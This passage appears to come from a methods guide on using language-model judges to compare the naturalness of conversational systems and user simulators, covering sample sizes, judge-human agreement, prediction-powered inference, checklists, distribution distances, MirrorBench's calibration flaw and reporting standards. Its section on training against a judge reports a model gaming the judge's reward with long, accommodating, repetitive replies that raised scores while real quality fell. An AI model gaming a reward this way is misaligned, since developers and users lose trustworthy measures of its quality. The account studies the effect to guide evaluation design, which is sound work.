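Measuring agreement requires several raters per pair, but the gap can be measured more precisely by spreading the same number of ratings over more pairs. If 0.50 of the variance of 1.44 comes from real variation between prompts and 0.94 from differences between raters' answers, 600 ratings give a standard error of 0.049 with one rater on each of 600 pairs, and 0.064 with three raters on each of 200 pairs. A reasonable compromise is three raters on about 100 pairs and one on each of the rest.

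The number of pairs depends mostly on the smallest gap that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with one rating per pair and many raters:

| True gap | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 46 |
| 0.3 points | 126 |
| 0.2 points | 283 |
| 0.1 points | 1,130 |

For pairwise comparisons without ties, the team needs about 200 pairs to detect a 60% win rate and about 780 to detect a 55% win rate. Clear preferences take fewer votes. In the chatbot battles that Han and Kim studied, 25 votes were enough for 15 of the 23 pairs with a clear favourite.

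Small gaps are expensive for voice systems in particular. Just listening to 283 pairs of five-minute calls takes about 47 hours.

### Single conversations or whole systems

The claim that X is more natural than Y only requires the judge to agree with human raters on which system is better. Their agreement on single conversations matters if the team wants to use the judge to pick out individual conversations, for instance to remove unnatural ones from training data.

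In Contreras's study, people and a panel of three judges rated answers from 25 language models on qualities such as caution and wordiness. On single answers, people agreed only modestly with each other, with coefficients from 0.18 to 0.43. Averaging the ratings for each model, with a median of 37 human ratings per model, removed much of the random disagreement, and the human and judge scores then had a mean correlation of 0.51.

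Averaging the ratings of language-model judges doesn't remove a consistent bias. Their average wordiness ratings correlated with the actual word count at 0.87, compared with only 0.44 for people's averages, so the judges were mostly measuring length.

High agreement on single conversations doesn't guarantee the right gap either. Suppose people find 70 of X's 100 conversations natural and 70 of Y's. A judge wrongly accepts 15 of X's unnatural conversations and wrongly rejects 15 of Y's natural ones. It matches people on 85% of conversations for both systems, but its scores are 85 for X and 55 for Y. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a judge that matches the human labels on a share $r$ of items can misstate a system's score by as much as $1-r$ in either direction, so only gaps larger than $2(1-r)$ are certain to have the right sign.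 A real judge's errors will often partly cancel, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether they do, so the team has to measure the gap in the human ratings themselves.

### Correlations that depend on bad conversations

A judge can correlate well with people on a mixture of good and bad conversations and hardly at all on the good ones. Sayyad and colleagues' recordings included 57 that they had deliberately damaged, for example with noise or dead air. They calculated the correlations for audio clarity with and without these:

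| | All 209 recordings | 152 undamaged recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Between human raters | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Between judge and human raters | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Nobody's hearing got worse between the two columns. If two raters hear the same quality, which varies across recordings with a standard deviation of $s_q$, and each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $s_\varepsilon$, their correlation is

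$$\frac{s_q^2}{s_q^2+s_\varepsilon^2}$$

When both are 1, the result is 0.5. If the recordings become more alike and $s_q$ falls to 0.25, the result falls to 0.06, even though the raters are just as careful as before.

Sayyad and colleagues conclude that the judge can act as a fourth rater on most qualities, because it correlates with human raters about as well as they correlate with each other. But on the undamaged recordings, the correlation between human raters was at most 0.14 for six of the eight qualities, including the naturalness of the voice's rhythm and intonation, so a judge giving random scores would have come close to it.

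People and the judge lowered different ratings for the damaged recordings. When the researchers distorted eight clips by cutting off the peaks of the sound, people lowered their clarity rating on all eight but did not lower their rating for natural intonation on any. The judge lowered its intonation rating on four clips and its clarity rating on none.

Other studies show the same loss of correlation. In Züfle and colleagues' study, the best judge could tell the most successful conversations from the least successful 94% of the time, but it got only 66% right on more ordinary pairs, where picking the longer conversation got 61%. One of the scores that Asonitis and colleagues tested picked the listeners' favourite 91% of the time on faulty audio and 50% on clean commercial speech. The scores still ranked a clean clip above a noisy copy of itself at least 98% of the time. Averaging by system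 raised the best correlation from 0.46 to 0.84 on one collection of faulty audio, but on the clean collections it reached 0.50 at most.

Passing a test with stilted rewrites therefore shows only that a judge can detect large faults. If X and Y are both good, the team has to compare the judge's ratings with human ratings of X's and Y's own conversations.

### Combining human and judge ratings

Human ratings are accurate on average for the people they represent, but there are far fewer of them than judge ratings, which may be biased. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error of a judge's gap is only 0.027, so a bias of 0.06 points is enough to make a false gap statistically significant.

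For this reason, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores. In simulations with several common agreement measures, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge agreed with people almost perfectly. This is probably because scores with little noise have a small standard error, so even a slight bias can produce a significant result.

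Rescaling the judge's scores doesn't solve this. Züfle and colleagues use 32 conversations with known human scores to stretch and shift each judge's scores to match the average and spread of the human scores. This puts different judges on one scale, even for AI conversations that weren't used in the fitting. But every conversation keeps its place in the judge's ranking, and if X has the higher average before rescaling, it still does afterwards.

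Prediction-powered inference corrects the gap itself. The team averages the judge's gap over many pairs, then adds the average difference between the human and judge gaps on a smaller set that both have rated:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-d_j)$$

Here $d$ is the judge's rating of X minus its rating of Y on one prompt, and $h$ is the same difference in human ratings. The first sum covers the $N$ pairs that only the judge rated, and the second covers the $n$ pairs that both the judge and people rated.

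Suppose the judge's gap is 0.30 on 2,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs, its gap is 0.28 and the human gap is 0.12. The correction is $0.12-0.28=-0.16$, so the combined estimate is $0.30-0.16=0.14$. If the judge overrates X by the same amount on average in both sets, the error cancels.

The standard error has one part from each sum:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_d^2}{N}+\frac{s_d^2+s_h^2-2\rho\,s_d\,s_h}{n}}$$

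where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and judge differences. With both standard deviations at 1.2 and a correlation of 0.8, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.44}{2000}+\frac{0.576}{200}}=0.060$$

compared with 0.085 for the 200 human ratings alone. The estimate of 0.14 is then significant, with a z-score of 2.3, while the human gap of 0.12 isn't, with a z-score of 1.4. If the correlation is only 0.2, the second numerator grows to 2.304 and the standard error to 0.111. The poor judge has made the estimate worse than ignoring it would. With these numbers of pairs, the correlation has to exceed 0.55 for the plain method to help.

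The tuned version avoids this by giving the judge a weight, $\lambda$. With $\bar h$ for the human gap, and $\bar d_N$ and $\bar d_n$ for the judge's gaps on the large and small sets,

$$\hat g_\lambda=\bar h+\lambda(\bar d_N-\bar d_n),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\rho\,s_h/s_d}{1+n/N}$$

A weight of 1 gives the plain method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. This formula gives 0.73 for the good judge and 0.18 for the poor one.

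| Correlation | Human ratings alone | Plain | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.085 | 0.111 | 0.083 |

With the best weight, the tuned estimate is never less precise than the human ratings alone. But the team has to estimate the weight from the same small set, and a poor estimate can lose some of the benefit. Arawjo's software, evalstats, makes the weight more stable for small sets and does not produce statistics from fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and too poor if it is below 0.2. The correlation of 0.39 that Calò and colleagues found for naturalness would give a $\rho^2$ of 0.15, although they measured it on single sentences, not on differences between systems.

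The correction works only if the human-rated pairs are drawn at random from the same kind of pairs as the rest. It also has to be measured on outputs from X and Y themselves. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that comparing two systems is less reliable than scoring one, because the judge may make different errors on each. For the same reason, a correction measured on an older version of X may be wrong for the current one.

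### How many human ratings a judge can save

With unlimited judge ratings, the tuned method makes each human rating worth as much as

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

ratings without a judge. That is 2.8 for a correlation of 0.8 and 1.04 for 0.2. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better when both human and judge scores are yes-or-no and the human-rated items are a random sample.

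They also prove that the factor can't exceed 2 if the judge matches the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds at its own task. Suppose people call 90% of X's conversations natural and the judge matches them on 85%. The team still needs at least half as many human ratings as it would without a judge, however many conversations the judge rates. They prove a similar limit for judges that give graded scores, but only for the tuned method.

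In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor for yes-or-no judge scores stayed below 2 except when strong models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. When the judge gave graded scores on the exam questions, the factor also slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was only 5% less accurate than the judge. The judges were old by 2026, and better judges' scores may correlate more closely with people's. Dorner and colleagues note that the limit of 2 doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where the team can train a specialised judge.

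In a close pairwise comparison, a judge can easily agree with people more often than X wins, so the limit of 2 usually doesn't apply, but this rarely helps. When the human and judge verdicts are both split about evenly, the correlation is twice the agreement rate, minus 1, so the judge has to agree with people on more than 85% of pairs for the factor to reach 2. At 60% agreement, roughly the rate in the group chats when people had a favourite, the factor is 1.04.

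### When the raters don't all rate the same conversations

Online raters often complete only a few items, so no group of people rates the whole set. Earlier tests of whether a language model judge can replace a human rater need such a group. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that works without one, as long as each item has at least three human ratings from any raters.

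The test draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, then calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It replaces one of the three ratings with the judge's, calculates alpha again, and repeats this many times with new samples. The judge passes if the data rule out an increase in disagreement of more than a set percentage, 10% by default. For example, if alpha among people is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and may rise to 0.66, so alpha with the judge included may not fall below 0.34.

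Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), and in 47% with the best of several prompts for each. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues recommend it only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared opinion for a judge to preserve. The human panels in the legal and astronomy studies would both have been below that threshold.

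A judge can pass the test by matching the typical rater while mispredicting the ratings of a smaller group, such as second-language speakers. If the team knows which group each rating came from, it can run the test separately for each group. The test also evaluates ratings of single items, so a judge could pass and still give X's conversations a small bonus that changes the gap. Adding that bonus to one rating in three would barely change alpha, but it would show up in the human-minus-judge correction.

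## Designing a measure that depends less on the judge

Correcting a judge with human ratings costs money each time X or Y changes. The judge needs less correction if the team starts from questions that different judges answer the same way, or from comparisons with real people.

### Narrower questions

For the pharmacy conversations, the team might replace the single rating from 1 to 5 with narrower questions, each with a rule for answering it:

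| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Does the customer ask again for something the assistant has already answered? | Asking for more detail doesn't count |
| Does each reply address the customer's last question? | "I don't know" counts as addressing it |
| Does the customer praise the assistant? | A plain "thanks" doesn't count |
| Is any customer message longer than 40 words? | A program counts the words |

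*Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) gives two reasons why such checklists make judges more consistent. Specific questions leave little room for interpretation, and when there are several, misreading one has little effect on the score. With ten equally weighted questions, one misreading moves the score by a tenth of the scale. Using several questions doesn't help if the judge misreads all ten in the same direction.

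Checklists can greatly raise agreement between judges. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of answers to unsolved biomedical questions, the rank correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82 when a fixed checklist replaced free scoring. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' full rankings of sixteen models. Three judges from three developers scored the quality of the models' answers to 1,000 real requests in Brazilian Portuguese. The table shows how many models had the same rank under the two judges that agreed least, and the average gap between neighbouring models on a 100-point scale.

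| Scoring method | Same rank | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 7 of 16 | 2.24 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 14 of 16 | 2.22 |
| Yes-or-no questions, filtered | 16 of 16 | 3.26 |

The filtering removed 35% of the questions, such as those that every model passed. It relied mostly on the same three judges' verdicts on the same 16 models, so the perfect agreement may not hold for new models. The rise from 7 to 14 is better evidence because it involved no filtering. But the rankings under the overall score were already very similar (average correlation 0.986), so most of the improvement was in the order of models ranked close together.

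A shared checklist can also replace each judge's bias with the bias of whoever wrote the checklist. GPT-5.2 wrote the checklist questions for Prosa, with one of its own answers among the three reference answers, and then ranked first. Two of the three judges also ranked it first when they gave a single overall score, but they saw a checklist as guidance then too. Prosa has no human ratings to check the result against.

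*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement isn't enough for questions about rare faults. If two judges each find repetition in 3 of 100 conversations, but never in the same one, they still agree on 94% of the conversations.

### Two judges on the same spoken conversations

*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used a judge only for closed questions. In each of 7,560 one-minute conversations, two full-duplex models, which are voice models that can listen and speak at the same time, played assigned roles. The judge, Claude Opus 5, read anonymous transcripts and answered questions such as whether a speaker kept to its role (yes, partly or no) or which option the pair had chosen. A program computed the other measures, including whether the chosen option was correct and how long each model spoke.

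Claude Sonnet 5 then judged every conversation again. The scores were proportions from 0 to 1, averaged for each combination of model, partner and task. Across 36 of these averages, the two judges differed by a mean of 0.04, and both ranked the models in the same order in every comparison. They disagreed more often about individual conversations. For example, they gave different answers 13% of the time about whether a speaker had kept to its role with a cooperative partner. Some of these disagreements evidently cancelled out in the averages.

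Both judges come from Anthropic, so the study doesn't show whether another developer's judge would have kept the same order. Kim and colleagues report a comparison with human judgments only for the question about roles. Five experts answered that question for 140 speakers. Their majority answer matched Opus's for 89.3% of speakers and Sonnet's for 85.0%, while the experts matched each other for 77% to 88%.

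### What a list of questions misses

Kim and colleagues state that their scores don't measure how naturally a model converses. In one of their scenarios, a cook is rescuing a sauce while a neighbour keeps talking about an escaped dog. One model, Raon, kept to its role more often with partners who changed the subject like this than with cooperative ones (0.83 versus 0.68). A model can score well here by ignoring its partner, whereas a real cook would probably say something about the dog.

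A checklist covers only the faults its writers thought of, so a conversation can pass every question and still be one that nobody would have. Someone also has to decide how much each question counts. Suppose the share of conversations that avoid repetition is 20 percentage points higher for X than for Y, but the share with plausible wording is 15 points lower. With equal weights, X leads by 2.5 points. If wording counts double, Y leads by 3.3. The overall gap still depends on the weights, even though the judges no longer choose them, so the team should publish the gap for each question.

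Human raters can still usefully answer the broad question on a sample of conversations. If they find Y more natural even though X does better on every item, the list is missing something important.

### Showing the judge a real conversation

A judge that sees only one conversation has to rely on its own idea of how people talk. Showing it a real conversation about the same task gives it an example to compare against. The judge can compare X and Y separately with the same real people, and the gap is then the difference between their win rates. This doesn't make the measure independent of the judge, since the simulator's margin over real users in MirrorBench still changed when the judge did.

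Some judges can barely tell real users from simulated ones. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with a chatbot, and generated 3,549 more with three user simulators. A small Gemini model given only a prompt distinguished the real conversations from the simulated ones with 57% accuracy. Always answering "human" would have scored about 54%. After training on labelled examples, the same model reached 99%. A simple program that used only single words and pairs of words reached 92%, so the untrained judge missed differences that were easy to find.

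A classifier trained this way takes its standard from human data instead of a judge's idea of naturalness, but it has weaknesses as a measure of a gap. It gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being human, whichever simulator produced them. When every system scores close to zero, the scores can't show which is more natural.

The classifier also learns traits specific to the simulator it was trained on. A version trained on a simulator that followed a written prompt caught only 4% of the conversations from a simulator fine-tuned on real ones, while a version trained on the fine-tuned simulator caught 96% of the prompted simulator's conversations. The traits that identify a simulator may also be harmless. In a Google blog post also called *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) mention flawless grammar and overly predictable turn-taking, but a customer who writes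 flawless sentences isn't necessarily unnatural.

### Comparing whole distributions

A judge that reads one conversation at a time can't notice that a thousand simulated customers are all cheerful, because each one is plausible on its own. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares whole collections of conversations. Its framework, realsim, starts with about 1,000 real chatbot conversations on 16 subjects. Simulated users attempt the same tasks, and the researchers compare the two collections on eight features, including message length, errors, emotion and feedback to the chatbot.

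For features with categories, they use the total variation distance. If $p_i$ is the share of category $i$ among real users and $q_i$ its share among simulated ones, then

$$TV=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

Suppose real users praise the chatbot in 5% of messages, complain in 15% and do neither in 80%, while the figures for simulated users are 40%, 5% and 55%. The differences are 35, 10 and 25 points, and the distance is half their sum, or 35 points. For counts, the researchers use the Wasserstein distance, which is how much the values in one collection would have to change, on average, to match the other.

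| | Words per conversation | Distance in feedback | Distance in emotion | Distance in number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 524 | 45.3 | 18.7 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,102 | 27.3 | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Gemma 3 | 412 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 1.78 |

The last three simulators had a persona written for each task. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, comes closest to the real conversations in length and feedback, but GPT-5.2 comes closest in emotion and GPT-4o mini in the number of turns. UserLM had an advantage because its training data included one of the two sources of the real conversations.

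This method still uses a language model to label some features, such as feedback. When Liu and colleagues checked the labels for what users were trying to do, 77% of the labels the model assigned were right, and it assigned 88% of the labels it should have. If the model confuses the same labels equally often in both collections, its mistakes can only make the distance smaller. But if it makes different mistakes on simulated messages than on real ones, it can create a false difference.

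Two groups of real people also differ a little by chance. Meshi and colleagues compared separate groups of their participants and found no statistically detectable difference, whereas the simulators differed from people on most features. A team can split its own human conversations into halves and compare them. If the halves are 5 points apart, X being 2 points closer to people than Y means little.

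Meshi and colleagues also sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately unhelpful chatbot. Simulators trained only on conversations with the helpful chatbot still expressed more frustration with the unhelpful one, as people did. The simulator given only a written prompt mostly still sounded polite and patient. A system that resembles people in one setting may not in another, so the test should include some conversations that go badly.

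The shoppers reported their own frustration and satisfaction, so a judge's labels could be checked against their reports. The judge exaggerated the difference between the two chatbots. Its satisfaction ratings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.17 with the shoppers' own, and the ratings from outside human readers had a tau of 0.16. The judge and the readers agreed much more with each other, at 0.58, so the judge's labels are a better guide to a reader's impression than to the shopper's.

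Matching distributions is not enough to make a conversation natural. A system that inserted "lol" at random, as often as people write it, would match the human frequency. The trained classifier in ConvApparel also detected nearly all conversations from the simulators whose statistics were closest to those of humans.

### MirrorBench's control conditions

Hathidara and colleagues try to put different judges on a common scale with two controls. In the human-human control, the judge compares a real conversation with an identical copy of itself. The proxy-proxy control does the same with a simulated conversation. Both should score near 1 on GTEval, the similarity score. If a judge gives identical conversations only 0.9, a simulator that scores 0.85 is closer to the real conversations than it would seem on a scale that tops out at 1.

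In pairwise comparison, both controls should come out near 0.5, since there is nothing to choose between. With $\mu_{HH}$ and $\mu_{PP}$ for the average win rates in the two controls, Hathidara and colleagues rescale a simulator's win rate $s$ as

$$s_{cal}=\text{clip}\left(\frac{s-\mu_{PP}}{\max(10^{-6},\ \mu_{HH}-\mu_{PP})},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where "clip" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. A result near 1 is supposed to mean that the judge can't distinguish the simulator from a person.

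The formula fails for an unbiased judge, because both controls are then 0.5 and the denominator is one millionth:

| Simulator's win rate | Both controls 0.50 | Human-human 0.52, proxy-proxy 0.50 | Human-human 0.48, proxy-proxy 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A win rate of exactly 0.50, which should mean that the simulator is indistinguishable from a person, becomes 0. With 195 conversations and three verdicts on each, each control has a standard error of about 0.02 if the judge always picks the first of two identical texts, so differences of 0.02 between the controls can easily be chance.

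The minimum of one millionth prevents division by zero but doesn't make the result meaningful, and the implementation appendix contains no other remedy. The published win rates, such as 0.499 and 0.652, don't appear to be rescaled, since the formula would have turned almost all of them into 0 or 1. The problem therefore matters more for anyone who uses the rescaled score than for the paper's own comparisons.

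The pairwise controls also can't expose a judge's preference for long, polite or familiar text, although Hathidara and colleagues want them to. They pair two identical copies, which are equally long, polite and familiar. A better control would pair conversations by different real users and count how often the judge picks the longer one. Both users are human, so a judge that picks the longer conversation 75% of the time is treating length as a sign that the user is human.

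Rescaling works better when the two reference points are far apart. For pointwise ratings, a team could use real conversations and stilted rewrites of them as the reference points. Suppose judge A rates these 4.6 and 2.6 on average, and judge B rates them 4.0 and 3.0. A gap of 0.30 under A and a gap of 0.15 under B are then both 15% of the distance between that judge's reference points. Rescaling corrects for how widely each judge spreads its ratings, but not for its biases.

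### Counting words without a judge

MirrorBench also includes three statistics of word diversity that need no judge. MATTR moves a window of 50 words along the text and averages the share of different words inside it. HD-D is the share of different words to expect in a random sample of 42. Yule's K measures repetition:

$$K=10^4\,\frac{\sum_i i^2V_i-N}{N^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the text, and $V_i$ is the number of different words that occur exactly $i$ times. A text of ten different words has a K of 0. If instead eight words occur once and one occurs twice, K is $10^4\times(8+4-10)/100=200$.

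The measure then reports how many standard deviations each statistic is from the human average on the same dataset. The best score is 0, because a simulator with a richer vocabulary than real users is also unlike them.

These statistics often differ from the judge's ratings. The Claude judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet the most human-like simulators on all four datasets. On QULAC, a dataset of very short exchanges that clarify a search, every simulator's wording was less varied than people's. On ClariQ, another dataset of clarifying questions, Claude 4 Sonnet's wording was more varied than people's. GPT-4o was closer to people in diversity, but the judge generally rated it less realistic.

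Hathidara and colleagues suggest that the simulators' wording on QULAC was more templated. Length could also be responsible. The human texts there are so short that MATTR reduces to the number of distinct words divided by the total. That ratio falls as a text gets longer, so a simulator that writes more than people do will seem less varied.

Two teams that use the same software will get the same word statistics, which is an advantage over judges. But the statistics capture very little of what makes a conversation natural. Yule's K and HD-D ignore word order, so shuffling all the words in a conversation wouldn't change them.

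### When the system has learned from the judge

Any of these measures becomes less trustworthy once a developer uses it to improve the system. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce the next line of everyday conversations. In one approach, another copy of the same model judged the replies and rewarded them for matching the meaning and information of the real reply. In the other, the model learned directly from the real replies.

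Human raters then chose between each model's reply and the real one. Predictive fit is the average log-probability that a model gave to the real replies, and values closer to zero are better.

| Training | Predictive fit | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
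| Real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, even though the training made the replies worse. The model learned to write long, overly accommodating replies, repeat earlier lines and offer several alternatives in brackets. When Gandhi and colleagues added a reward based on length, the model learned other ways to raise its score without improving its replies.

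Checking the judge beforehand had not prevented this. On ordinary replies, its scores had correlated at above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, but training produced kinds of replies that the check had not covered. The tricks worked less well on Claude, which was not used in training. A stronger judge would probably be harder to fool, but the example still shows why the judge that scores a system should be different from the one that trained it.

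Choosing between finished versions produces a milder form of the same effect. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of X. Their true naturalness varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and so does judge A's bias towards them. The version that A rates highest will score about 0.26 points above average in A's ratings, and half of that lead will be bias. Testing on new conversations won't remove the bias, because A will favour that version just as much there. A judge with unrelated biases would show a lead of only about 0.13 points. The team should therefore reserve one judge for the final comparison and keep its ratings from everyone who works on X, including anyone who writes its prompts or filters its training data.

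### What the report should contain

A reader who doubts the gap should be able to run the comparison again, or at least recalculate it. That requires:

- **The exact model version.** Hathidara and colleagues list full version names, such as claude-sonnet-4-20250514. The names are more useful than dates of access, which their paper gives as October to December 2024, before three of the four commercial models existed. Liu and colleagues name GPT-5 as the model that labelled their conversations in one place and GPT-5 mini in another.
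- **The settings.** These include the temperature, any reasoning setting, the maximum length of a reply and whether the software stored earlier answers. MirrorBench can reuse a judge's answers for 30 days. A rerun that reads stored answers will match the first run perfectly, which says nothing about how consistent the judge is.
- **The full prompt.** It should include any definition, examples and checklist, and the report should say who or what wrote them.
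- **How the order was handled.** The report should say whether each pair ran in both orders or in one random order, and what happened when the verdict changed.
- **The tie rule.** In *MindTailor* (2026), which compared emotional-support replies, pairs of judges agreed on 66% to 76% of comparisons when a tie counted as a verdict, and on 82% to 91% when the researchers left ties out. The number of ties also depends on the judge. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), four judges gave two answers the same total score on anywhere from 17 to 46 of 120 questions.
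- **Every verdict, with the conversations.** Readers can then apply another tie rule, test the difference between two judges' gaps or look for an effect of length, even after a company has retired the judge. Unreadable replies belong in the file too. If privacy rules out publishing the conversations, the team can still release the verdicts with prompt numbers and message lengths.
- **Every judge tried.** This includes judges that the team dropped and any judge that helped to train X or to choose between its versions.
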